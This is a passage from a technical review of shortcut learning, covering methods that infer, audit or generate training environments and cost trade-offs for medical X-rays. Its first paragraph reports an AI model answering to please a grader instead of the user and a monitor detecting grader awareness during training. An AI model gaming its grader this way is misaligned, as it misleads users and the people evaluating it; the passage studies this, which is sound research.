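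The other family of remedies, marking the relevant part of the input, would help only when the prompt contains information about the grader that can be masked. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewards even ones, and a late version of o3 answered 4. A developer could mark that note as irrelevant. In the experiments with invented documents, however, the model had learned about the grader in training, so the prompt did not need to mention it. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading.

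## Whether missing environments can be inferred or generated

Many datasets have no environment labels, sometimes because someone mixed the sources, as with MNIST. Some researchers argue that environments can be inferred from a model's mistakes. If a shortcut works for most examples, a model that relies on it will make its mistakes on the rest, and a developer can use those mistakes to divide the data into environments. Other researchers generate the missing environments by altering the images. But pooled inputs and labels do not determine which features are core, so each of these methods needs an assumption or extra information to identify them.

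### Splitting the data by a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method called EIIL, which has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually with ordinary pooled training.
2. Keep that model fixed and give each example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments. Adjust these probabilities until IRM's gradient penalty for the reference model is as large as possible.
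3. Assign the examples to environments according to the probabilities, and train a new model on them with IRM or Group DRO.

In symbols, with *q*ᵢ(*e*) as the probability that example *i* belongs to environment *e*, the second step is:

maximize Σₑ ‖∇ (1/*N*) Σᵢ *q*ᵢ(*e*) ℓ(*w*·Φ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)‖ over *q*, with the gradient taken with respect to *w* at *w* = 1.0.

EIIL's second step changes the environments to make IRM's penalty large for a given model, whereas IRM itself changes the model to make the penalty small in given environments.

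Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the shortcut, the split that most violates invariance puts the examples where the shortcut matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. In the archive of 10,000 cow and camel photographs, suppose the codes record the animal and the reference model has learned the terrain. The split then puts the photographs where the terrain matches the animal in one environment and the rest in the other.

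| | Inferred environment 1 | Inferred environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 8,500 | 1,500 |
| Share where the terrain fits the code | 100% | 0% |
| Share where the animal fits the code | 75% | 75% |

The terrain's fit differs by 100 points between the inferred environments, compared with only 10 points between the two countries, while the animal's fit is still the same in both environments. Inferred environments can therefore be more informative than recorded ones. On Colored MNIST, which has the same proportions as this example, Creager and colleagues reached 68.4% test accuracy with inferred environments and 65.5% with the original ones. On Waterbirds, inferred environments raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for Group DRO with true group labels.

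These results depend on the reference model using the shortcut. When Creager and colleagues reduced the label noise in Colored MNIST below 10%, shape became the better predictor, and a model trained on the pooled data learned to use it. EIIL then built environments in which shape was unstable, and failed. It did well at every noise level when the reference model was hand-coded to use colour. On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a partly trained reference model, perhaps because networks learn easy features such as background colour first.

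A simpler variant sorts the examples by their loss instead of optimizing the penalty. It splits the examples randomly into two halves and trains the reference model on one, using a loss that emphasizes examples the model already classifies confidently. After each pass, it moves the examples that fit the model's rule into that half and the others out. The model trains on more and more examples that follow its rule, which is meant to keep it relying on the shortcut even when the core feature is the better predictor. The method still requires the model to pick up the shortcut first.

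Even with a suitable reference model, the most extreme split is not always useful. Creager and colleagues grouped a large set of online comments by the reference model's output, then put the two classes within each group into different environments. Any split of this kind violates invariance as much as possible, including one that puts all toxic comments in one environment and all harmless ones in the other. That split would have the same problem as the COVID-19 X-rays in which each class came from a different source. The split they used separated the reference model's errors from its correct answers, and worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%.

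### Giving mistakes more weight

A developer can also use the mistakes without an invariance method. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a model for a limited number of steps, collect the training examples it misclassifies, and train a second model that minimizes:

λ · (sum of losses on the misclassified examples) + (sum of losses on the others)

This method (JTT) raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points across four image and text datasets, closing 75% of the gap between pooled training and Group DRO. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points.

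The weight λ matters in the archive example. If the first model follows the terrain, it misclassifies 1,500 photographs. With a weight of about 5.7, those photographs count as much as the other 8,500, so the terrain matches the code in half of the weighted data, while the animal still matches it in 75%. With a weight of 20, the terrain contradicts the code in 78% of the weighted data, so a model could do better by reversing the terrain rule than by looking at the animal.

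JTT assumes that a model of limited complexity learns easy shortcuts before it learns the examples that contradict them. If the first model trains for too long, it may fit every example and leave no mistakes to collect. Learning from Failure, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues use for comparison, makes the same assumption but also uses a loss that pushes one model towards easy examples. It trains a second model at the same time, giving more weight to the examples that are hard for the biased one.

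Liu and colleagues use a small validation set with group labels to choose the number of training steps and the weight, so someone must still know what the shortcut is. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) object that this defeats the purpose of discovering environments. In the published results they compare, JTT's worst-group accuracy falls without such labels from 86.7% to 71.2% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 48.3% on the celebrity photographs. EIIL's accuracy falls from 78.7% to 64.5% and from 77.8% to 41.7% on the same two datasets.

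Their own method, XRM, needs no group labels:

1. Divide the training data at random and train one of two "twin" networks on each half.
2. During training, check each example with the twin that did not train on it. If that twin is confidently wrong, replace the example's label with the wrong prediction, with a probability that rises with confidence. With two classes, a wrong prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time.
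3. Choose the training settings that leave the most labels changed.
4. Restore the original labels. Put the examples that either twin gets wrong in one environment and the rest in the other.

The changed labels make both twins rely more on the shortcut, so their mistakes separate the minority examples more cleanly. With these environments, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on the celebrity photographs, slightly higher than with human group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues also tried XRM on five DomainBed datasets, using CORAL as the training method. On four of them, accuracy with inferred environments was within about a percentage point of accuracy with recorded ones. On the fifth, it was 35.9% with inferred environments and 42.0% with recorded ones.

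Inferring environments has also worked outside classification. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) reports that, for data from dynamical systems, inferred environment labels worked as well as known labels or better.

### What pooled data cannot reveal

All the classification methods above need some way to make the reference model pick the shortcut. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the pooled data offer no help with this. The paper concerns graphs, such as molecules, but the arithmetic is the same for photographs. The core feature disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the shortcut disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. With 1,000 examples from each environment, the counts are:

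| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features fit the label | 720 | 560 | 1,280 |
| Only the core feature fits | 80 | 240 | 320 |
| Only the shortcut fits | 180 | 140 | 320 |
| Neither fits | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Share where the core feature fits | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share where the shortcut fits | 90% | 70% | 80% |

With environment labels, the shortcut is easy to identify. Swapping the two features leaves the pooled column unchanged, so that column alone can't show which feature is the shortcut. This makes the example harder than the cow and camel archive, where the terrain predicted the code better than the animal did and a method could at least treat the stronger predictor as the likely shortcut. Chen and colleagues prove an impossibility result for graphs, similar to the more general result of Lin and colleagues.

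EIIL and XRM succeed on standard tests because networks learn some features more easily than others, and in those tests the easier feature is usually the shortcut. To test cases where it is not, Pezeshki and colleagues made two pairs of coloured-digit datasets. The two datasets in each pair are indistinguishable once their environments are pooled. At test time, the non-core feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Each row of the table shows one pair.

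| Fit with the label in the pooled data | Shape is core: pooled training | Shape is core: XRM | Colour is core: pooled training | Colour is core: XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | 37% | 71% | 85% | 57% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | 67% | 82% | 75% | 40% |

XRM helps when shape is core and hurts when colour is core, and the training data can't be used to tell which case applies. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern with EIIL, which scored 67.2% when shape was core and 17.8% when colour was. These methods are therefore a reasonable choice for someone who has grounds from outside the training data to believe that the easiest feature is a shortcut.

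Chen and colleagues respond by assuming variation consistency, which rules out cases like the one with two equally good predictors by requiring the same feature to be the stronger predictor in every environment. They argue that this assumption also resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, on which the archive is based. But the terrain is the stronger predictor in both countries whether the codes record the animal or the terrain, so both histories satisfy the assumption. Choosing between them still requires a reference model known to rely on the shortcut.

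### Adding a record of time or place

Lin and colleagues propose using auxiliary information *Z*, such as the time or place of each observation. This is less than a full set of environment labels, because nobody has to decide in advance where one environment ends and another begins. Their method, ZIN, learns the split and the model together:

minimize over the model, and maximize over the split: *R*(*w*, Φ) + λ Σₖ [ *R*ₖ(*w*, Φ) − *R*ₖ(*w*ₖ, Φ) ]

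*R* is the average loss on all the data, and *R*ₖ is the loss in inferred environment *k*. The difference in brackets is the improvement from replacing the shared classifier *w* with *w*ₖ, the best classifier for that environment. The split must be a function ρ(*Z*) of the auxiliary information, so it cannot depend directly on whether a model classified an example correctly.

Suppose each photograph in the archive has a recorded longitude, and the two countries lie on opposite sides of a meridian. Splitting the photographs at that meridian recovers which country each came from, and with it the information missing from the pooled data.

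ZIN needs two conditions. Let *H* stand for the uncertainty about the label that remains once certain features are known.

- **The core features stay invariant.** For every possible split, *H*(*Y* | core, ρ(*Z*)) = *H*(*Y* | core). Once the core features are known, the auxiliary information must say nothing more about the label.
- **Every shortcut varies.** For each shortcut there is some split for which *H*(*Y* | shortcut) − *H*(*Y* | shortcut, ρ(*Z*)) is at least a fixed positive amount.

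Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, ZIN finds the core features if and only if these conditions hold. If the first fails, ZIN discards a core feature, and if the second fails, it keeps a shortcut. EIIL violates the first condition because it can assign each example to an environment individually, using that example's label.

In experiments, ZIN's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of auxiliary information. One task was to recognize smiles, and the shortcut was gender, which ZIN did not receive. With one other facial attribute as auxiliary information, ZIN's worst accuracy across the test environments was 47.6%, the same as for pooled training. It rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0%.

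Another experiment trained models to classify land cover from satellite data on other continents, then tested them on Africa. Pooled training scored 58.3%, ZIN with climate variables 62.5%, and ZIN with latitude and longitude 66.1%. Lin and colleagues explain that climate helps to predict land cover, which violates the first condition. EIIL scored 64.8% without auxiliary information, so a reference model that happens to suit the task can do better than poorly chosen auxiliary information.

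#### Conditions that are hard to check

To test the first condition, a developer would have to know the core features, which the method is supposed to find. Pezeshki and colleagues note this difficulty for inferred environments in general, and Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of ZIN. In practice, the developer has to argue from how the data were produced that the condition holds. Splitting photographs by date could make the core feature look unstable, even though the date does not change which animal is in a photograph. If the people entering the codes became more careful over the years, for example, the animal might match 70% of the early codes and 80% of the late ones.

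Arjovsky and colleagues warn against arbitrary splits, which can also introduce new spurious correlations. The warning applies even to a split that ignores the codes. For example, if the codes record the animal, someone might divide the archive by whether each animal stands in its usual terrain.

| | Usual terrain | Unusual terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 6,750 | 3,250 |
| Share where the animal fits the code | 94% | 35% |
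| Share where the terrain fits the code | 94% | 65% |

The animal now seems less stable than the terrain. The two features are still invariant when taken together, because together they determine which environment the photograph is in. Exact IRM would therefore keep both and learn the same predictor as pooled training.

Constructed environments can be partly checked. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) tests whether the input features predict the constructed environment labels, and whether any link between environment and class label runs through those features. All its datasets passed. These checks can detect a split that carries no information, but they cannot show that the core feature is stable. The split by date could pass both checks, since newer photographs may look different while the proportions of cows and camels stay the same.

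### Painting new environments

A developer who knows which part of the image matters can create environments instead of searching for them. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, do this in four steps:

1. Locate the object by its class name and outline it with a segmentation model.
2. Use an image generator to replace everything outside the outline, with four text prompts per image. For Waterbirds, the prompts describe an ocean, a lake, mountains and a forest.
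3. Train a network to produce similar representations for two versions of the same object and different ones for other objects.
4. Add a classifier and train it on the groups in equal proportion for two epochs, then with Group DRO.

For two versions with representations *u* and *v*, the loss in the third step is

−log [ exp(sim(*u*, *v*)/τ) / Σₙ exp(sim(*u*, *n*)/τ) ]

where sim measures similarity, τ is a constant and the sum runs over every other image in the batch. The loss is small when *u* is much closer to *v* than to the rest. A network cannot achieve this by encoding the background, because the two versions have different ones.

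If someone painted each animal in the archive into two pastures and two deserts, the terrain would match the code in 50% of the new images, compared with 85% of the originals. The animal would still match the code in 75% of them. The generated images would therefore serve as a third country, where the terrain does not predict the code.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. In MetaShift, the training images show cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, and the test images show both beside shelves. The NICO++ task is to tell foxes from wolves in autumn scenes and dim light, conditions deliberately left out of the prompts. Last-layer retraining adjusts only the final layer of a trained network, using data balanced across groups.

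| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Generated backgrounds | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The method clearly beats the alternatives in the table only on MetaShift. Its lead over last-layer retraining on the other two datasets is smaller than the variation between training runs. The method also uses group labels in both training and validation, so these scores do not measure how well generated backgrounds work without them. On Waterbirds, leaving out the third step reduced accuracy to 89.6%, below Group DRO's score without generated images. Yadav and colleagues conclude that adding the images is not enough, and that the network must also learn to treat the versions alike.

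This approach uses masks to create environments. Its advantage over penalizing attribution maps is that it changes the background itself, so it doesn't rely on a map of what the network used. But it has the same limits as masks, so a shortcut on the object itself remains across all four backgrounds. It also depends on a detector to outline the object, and the detector can miss it. The procedure drops images where this happens, and on NICO++ it kept 8,326 of a possible 10,030 images.

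Outlining the wrong part of an image can do more harm than adding no new images. Chen and colleagues analyse a method that combines the estimated core of one example with the background of another. If the method confuses the two in data with the archive's proportions, the true core feature fits the label in only 50% of the generated examples, while the shortcut still fits in 85%, so a model trained in this new environment learns to use the shortcut.

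In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) generate images without masks. They train an image generator on data where several features always occur together, and stop training before it reproduces the data too exactly. At that stage, it also produces new combinations of the features. They then train 100 classifiers to match the labels on real images but disagree with one another on the generated ones.

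In a set of faces where ethnicity, gender and age always went together, every ordinarily trained classifier relied mainly on ethnicity. When Scimeca and colleagues used generated images, at most 23% of the classifiers relied mainly on another feature, compared with 38% when they used real images of new combinations of these features. Using generated images therefore produces some alternatives to the shortcut, but a person still has to know which feature is core to choose among them.

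## What the two approaches demand of data collection

A developer whose dataset contains a shortcut can look for more sources of data or annotate the images they already have. The table compares what each option requires.

| | Several environments | Masks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed in advance | Which sources probably differ in how the shortcut relates to the label | Which part of the image contains the evidence |
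| Images to collect | Every class from at least two such sources, and for IRM more sources than shortcut dimensions | One source can be enough |
| Labels besides the class | The source of each image | Relevant or irrelevant pixels, in some or all images |
| Images needed for tuning | Some where the shortcut is missing or misleading | Some where the shortcut is missing or misleading |
| Shortcuts out of reach | Those that relate to the label in the same way at every source | Those on the relevant part of the image |

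Both kinds of method usually add a penalty to the classification loss, and tuning its weight on validation images that contain the shortcut leads to a value near zero. To choose the weight, the developer therefore needs OOD images, or a simulation of them such as digits in new colours. For masks, Ross and colleagues suggested avoiding this need by making the penalty about as large as the classification loss. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, count the need for OOD images among the main drawbacks of penalizing the background, and propose a method without a penalty weight.

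### Learning from a teacher's explanations

Their method, explanation distillation, uses two networks. The teacher already classifies the images without relying on the shortcut, and the student learns to produce the same attribution maps as the teacher. If *g*_T and *g*_S are the LRP maps of teacher and student for the same image and class, the loss is

‖*g*_T − *g*_S‖₁ / √(‖*g*_T‖₁ · ‖*g*_S‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all pixels. The researchers average this loss over several resolutions, because coarse maps may be easier to match. About half the time, the maps explain the class that the teacher considers most likely. Otherwise they explain another class, so the student also learns to reject a class for the teacher's reasons.

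In the basic version, the student copies the teacher's last layer, keeps it fixed, and trains on this loss alone. No other loss rewards the shortcut, so there is nothing to balance. The student can learn from images that all contain the shortcut, without masks or environment labels of its own. But someone has to supply the teacher, and Bassi and colleagues obtained theirs in three ways:

- **Coloured digits.** Every digit had its own colour in the student's training images. The teacher trained on randomly coloured digits.
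- **Dogs with ties.** All dogs of one breed wore a red necktie and all dogs of the other a purple bow tie. The teacher was CLIP, a large pretrained model that relates images to text.
- **COCO-on-Places.** Objects of nine kinds appeared on scenes that matched their class, so that every zebra stood in a sandy desert, for example. The teacher saw the same images with random noise in place of the scene, which requires a mask for each of them.

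The table shows accuracy on the digits and on COCO-on-Places when the colour or scene is the same as in training, new, or taken from another class. Output distillation trains the student to copy the teacher's class probabilities instead of its maps. The background penalties do not apply to the digits, because the colour is on the digit itself.

| Method | Digits: same | Digits: new | Digits: swapped | Objects: same | Objects: new | Objects: swapped |
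|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 100% | 16.9% | 0.2% | 73.4% | 20.6% | 9.8% |
| IRM | 99.7% | 60.2% | 53.2% | 80.9% | 45.2% | 28.8% |
| GAIN | – | – | – | 35.8% | 27.2% | 22.2% |
| RRR | – | – | – | 29.1% | 12.7% | 11.5% |
| ISNet | – | – | – | 26.0% | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Output distillation | 100% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 84.7% | 60.7% | 52.4% |
| LRP distillation | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 73.6% | 71.0% | 69.2% |
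| Teacher | 98.6% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

The students trained on LRP maps performed almost as well as their teachers. This has little practical value on the digits, since a developer could use the teacher instead. It matters more on COCO-on-Places, where the teacher's accuracy falls from about 70% to about 15% without masks and the student doesn't need them. However, that student's training began from the teacher's parameters, which gave it a head start.

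ISNet and RRR did worse than pooled training on new scenes, even though the researchers had set their penalty weights using OOD images. Both methods needed very high weights, which made it hard for training to converge. ISNet's poor result is surprising given its success on X-rays. COCO-on-Places has only 7,200 small training images, and the shortcut fills the whole background. The masks were still useful, since using them to replace the background with noise produced a teacher that scored 71.4%. Dembinsky and colleagues also found that altering the training images worked better than penalizing attribution maps.

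Neither masks nor environments can handle the dogs with ties, because the ties are on the dogs and every training image has one. When the two breeds swapped ties, the student scored 77.2% and pooled training 62.4%, a difference of 15 dogs in a test of 101 photographs. Output distillation scored 75.2%, two dogs fewer than the student, so this test can't show which kind of distillation is better. CLIP itself scored 96%, so there is reason to train the student only if CLIP is too large for the device.

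#### Which environments IRM received

Bassi and colleagues did not train IRM themselves, because data in which every image contains the shortcut have no useful environments. They took their IRM figures, including the 60.2% on the digits, from *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions* (Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), where 80% of the digits were coloured by class and the remaining 20% had other colours. Because of this difference in training data, the 60.2% does not by itself show that environments are much less useful than a good teacher.

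The rows for IRM and pooled training therefore report results from models trained on different data. When Ahmed and colleagues used pooled training on their own data, it scored 53.3% on digits in new colours, so IRM's advantage was 7 points rather than 43. On COCO-on-Places, where again only 80% of the scenes matched the class, pooled training scored 45.3% on new scenes and IRM did no better, at 45.2%.

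Ahmed and colleagues did not give IRM recorded environments either. They trained a pooled model for one epoch, then used a version of EIIL to infer two groups from its behaviour. On the digits, the inferred groups matched the true ones for 97% of the images, so wrong assignments explain little of the poor result.

The colours in the two groups probably explain more. In the larger group, each colour always goes with one digit, and none of these colours occurs in the smaller group. A network can therefore classify both groups correctly by using colour for images in the larger group's colours and shape for the rest. Exact IRM would accept this rule, because none of those colours appears with a different digit. In the Colored MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues, where IRM did well, both colours occur with both classes in each environment.

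Ahmed and colleagues tried a second version of the data, in which the smaller group had the same colours as the larger one but on different digits. Pooled training, which used no group labels, scored 85.1% on new colours and 97.6% on swapped ones. Recolouring a fifth of the images helped far more than switching from pooled training to IRM.

Tuning also made a large difference. The 60.2% came from settings chosen on images with the same colours as in training. The next table shows accuracy on new colours with those settings, and with settings chosen on a validation set whose colours appear in neither the training nor the test images.

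| Colours in the validation images | IRM | V-REx | Group DRO | PGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 60.2% | 60.7% | 52.2% | 63.6% |
| New | 63.8% | 72.1% | 71.5% | 98.2% |

PGI, for predictive group invariance, is the method that Ahmed and colleagues propose. For each class *c*, it averages the predicted probabilities over the images in each group and penalizes the difference:

λ Σ_c KL(average prediction in the smaller group ‖ average prediction in the larger group)

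KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two averages are equal. A network that relies on colour makes confident predictions for the larger group and uncertain ones for the smaller group. Relying on shape instead brings the two averages closer together.

IRM gained less than four points from better tuning, so its result on these digits is still weak. But PGI, with inferred groups and a suitable validation set, matched explanation distillation's 98.2%. PGI and distillation both depended on digits whose colours did not follow the class. PGI used them for tuning, and distillation used a whole training set of them to train the teacher.

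On COCO-on-Places, even tuning on a mixture of new and swapped scenes did not help the group-based methods much. The best score among them was 49.4% on new scenes and 36.3% on swapped ones, the latter from PGI. PGI's score on swapped scenes rose to 42.7% when it used the true groups instead of inferred ones. The distilled student scored about 70% on both kinds of scene, using a different network but harder training data. Masks were the more useful information here, as long as the developer used them to remove the background and not to penalize the maps.

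### Comparisons on medical images

Neither of these datasets resembles a hospital's. Bassi and colleagues used real X-rays in their ISNet experiments, but they didn't compare any networks trained with an invariance method. A fair comparison of the two families would need lung masks as well as both classes at every hospital, which the tuberculosis data lacked.

Other medical comparisons show how much results depend on labels and tuning. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares its distillation method with Group DRO and Just Train Twice, using the settings their inventors recommend without adjusting them to the new data. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) warns that methods of this kind are very sensitive to the strength of their penalty. It proposes a tuning procedure to make comparisons fairer,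 since an untuned method may do worse because of its settings.

Distillation still requires better data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes versions in which the teacher trains on curated or balanced data, which someone has to assemble.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* studies a shortcut in detecting collapsed lungs. Many patients with the condition have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it, and a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead. Masking everything outside the lungs would not fully remove this shortcut, because the tube often overlaps the lung in the image. A model that relies on the tube is overconfident for patients with a drain and underconfident for those without. The remedy is to calibrate the predictions in each group as if the disease were equally common in both. This outperformed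 the alternatives by large margins, but it requires knowing which patients have drains.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested correction methods under conditions common in medicine, with few images and a very strong shortcut that also appears in the validation data. They compared Group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods based on explanations of the model's decisions. The explanation-based methods generally did better. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered images to the training data to break the link between shortcut and label. It was the only one of the five that did not need group labels.

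Since such labels are rarely available, Delzer and Bender also ran the other four methods with labels from a partly automatic procedure. The procedure clusters the attribution maps of many images so that a person can label a whole cluster at once. It had trouble with complex features and very small groups.

Small groups also made tuning unreliable. If the validation set has only ten images that contradict the shortcut, misclassifying one more of them lowers the measured accuracy on that group by ten percentage points. The study includes neither IRM nor pixel masks, so its results don't show which family is better. But the same problem affects any method whose penalty weight is chosen using a few such images.

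### What masks and hospitals cost

Masks can take little work to obtain when a segmentation network draws them, as one did for ISNet's COVID-19 training images, or when a public collection supplies them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) cites CheXmask, a large public set of anatomical masks for chest X-rays from many centres. A developer whose images are in such a collection only needs to check the masks.

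Unusual annotations still take manual work. To create the dogs with ties, Bassi and colleagues marked the neck of each dog by hand. They used only two breeds, about 300 of the 20,580 photographs in the original collection, to limit both marking time and computing time. Explanation distillation took about an hour on the digits but about 70 hours on the dogs, with a single graphics card and only 160 training photographs.

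Labeling images by environment costs almost nothing if the files record where each image came from. The main expense is obtaining images from another hospital, which may require signing legal agreements, removing patients' names and reconciling different ways of recording a diagnosis. These costs vary between projects, so a break-even point is more useful than a single cost estimate.

#### An X-ray example

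Suppose a developer has 10,000 chest X-rays from one hospital and can either add masks to 2,000 of them or obtain data from two, four or eight further hospitals. Ghitu and colleagues found masks on a fifth of the training examples sufficient in their experiments. The example also makes these assumptions:

- Half the patients at every hospital have pneumonia.
- A cloudy patch in the lungs agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of images everywhere.
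- The type of scanner, portable or fixed, agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of images at the first hospital.
- Each further hospital supplies 1,000 images and uses both types of scanner on sick and healthy patients.
- A method works perfectly wherever it can work at all.

The scanner may leave a trace in the image outside the lungs, such as a printed word, or within the lungs, such as a change in brightness. The table shows accuracy at a new hospital that has only portable scanners.

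| Trace of the scanner | Link between scanner and diagnosis | With masks | With several hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word at the edge | Differs by hospital | 80% | 80% |
| Word at the edge | Same at every hospital | 80% | 50% |
| Brightness of the lungs | Differs by hospital | 50% | 80% |
| Brightness of the lungs | Same at every hospital | 50% | 50% |

Cost determines the choice between the two approaches only in the first case. A real scanner could leave both the word and a difference in brightness in its images, and a model that can no longer use the word may then rely on the brightness.

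The number of additional hospitals also matters for pooled training, which doesn't use IRM. The next table shows how often the scanner agrees with the diagnosis when the developer merges all the images. When the patch and scanner conflict, the best rule for the merged data is to use whichever is right more often, so pooled training drops the scanner once its agreement with the diagnosis falls below the patch's 80%.

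| Further hospitals | If scanner agrees in 90% of their images | If it agrees in 75% | If it agrees in 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 90% | 85.7% | 78.6% |
| 8 | 90% | 83.3% | 72.2% |

If the new hospitals use their scanners without regard to diagnosis, four of them are enough for a model trained on the pooled images to rely on the patch. If the scanner agrees with the diagnosis in 75% of their images, even eight are not enough. Environment labels help in this second case because they show that the rate of agreement differs between the first hospital, at 90%, and the new ones. One simple way to use the labels would be to weight every hospital equally, regardless of how many images it has. With four new hospitals, that would lower the weighted rate of agreement to 78%. If the new hospitals use their scanners the same way as the first, adding more of them does not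 help.

However, the developer cannot train on all the new hospitals, because one has to provide the tuning data and another the final test. With two new hospitals, only the original one is left for training. With four, there are three training environments, and with eight, there are seven. By the linear threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM could remove at most two shortcut dimensions with three training environments and at most six with seven, provided that the hospitals differ in enough respects. A developer who uses masks also needs tuning images, but can simulate some of them by using the outlines to replace the background.

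If drawing a mask by hand takes three minutes, and checking and correcting a machine-made one takes 30 seconds, the 2,000 masks take 100 hours to draw or about 17 hours to check and correct.

| Further hospitals | Hours per hospital at which costs match hand-drawn masks | Hours per hospital at which costs match corrected masks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 25 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 2.1 |

An agreement with a hospital probably takes at least about two hours of work, so with good machine-made outlines, making masks almost certainly takes less work than getting data from eight hospitals. It may also be quicker, because the estimate excludes time spent waiting for approval. But masks won't help if the shortcut is inside the lungs.

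The two approaches can also be combined. Suppose there are ten shortcut dimensions, seven of them outside the lungs. IRM alone would need eleven training environments. If masks removed those seven dimensions, IRM would need only four environments for the remaining three.

### Checks before relying on environments

A developer can find out with fairly little work whether a set of sources is likely to be useful. The developer should first count the images of each class at each source. If a source has only one class, the developer should find images of the missing class there or leave the source out. Repeating the count for each suspected shortcut shows whether the sources overlap. In the X-ray example, every hospital should have some sick and some healthy patients on each type of scanner.

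Next, the developer can measure how each suspected shortcut relates to the label at each source, ideally by examining sick and healthy patients separately. Otherwise, two hospitals that use their scanners in the same way could seem to differ only because one has more sick patients.

Detecting a small difference between hospitals takes many images. With 1,000 images from each of two hospitals, a gap between 90% and 75% agreement is about nine times its standard error, so it is easy to detect. A gap between 90% and 88% is only 1.4 times its standard error, and the developer would need about 4,400 images from each hospital for it to reach three standard errors.

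This check covers only the shortcuts that someone thought of. For the others, Zhou and colleagues recommend computing γ̂, their estimate of environment diversity, on the features of a pooled model. If γ̂ is small, the developer needs more diverse sources. If γ̂ is large but images are scarce, they advise collecting more images or reducing the number of features. Their formula for the critical number of images leaves out a constant, so a developer can use it to compare two plans but not to determine whether, say, 1,000 images are enough.

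Collecting more images can improve accuracy more than changing the method. On a version of Colored MNIST with diverse environments, Zhou and colleagues increased the training set from 500 images to 2,000. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 69% to 90% with pooled training and from 72% to 91% with IRM.

γ̂ needs a baseline because it is not zero even when the environments are identical. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.12 on the version of Colored MNIST with identical environments. One cause is sampling noise, since the highest of several noisy correlations always exceeds the lowest. With eight hospitals, noise alone would produce a γ̂ of about 0.28 for features unrelated to the label if each hospital supplied 100 images, and about 0.09 if each supplied 1,000. A developer can find the right baseline by shuffling the hospital labels among images of the same class and computing γ̂ again.

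γ̂ also depends on which network supplies the features. As Zhou and colleagues trained a network with IRM, γ̂ on its features fell from 0.040 to 0.011 and worst-group accuracy rose from 71% to 84%. The network was discarding colour, so the low value was not evidence that the environments were similar.

The last check is to hold out one source, train on the others with and without the environment labels, and compare the two models on the held-out source. That source should differ from the rest in some suspected shortcut. If a held-out hospital used its scanners the same way as the others, the shortcut would still work there, and the model that ignores the scanner would look worse.

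The developer should also measure accuracy for each combination of diagnosis and scanner, since a model can fail on the rare combinations and still have a high average. If the scanner agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of 1,000 images, only 50 sick patients were scanned on a fixed scanner. An accuracy of 70% on those 50 has a standard error of 6.5 points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. If the developer used one hospital's data to choose the penalty weight, the final test has to use data from another hospital.
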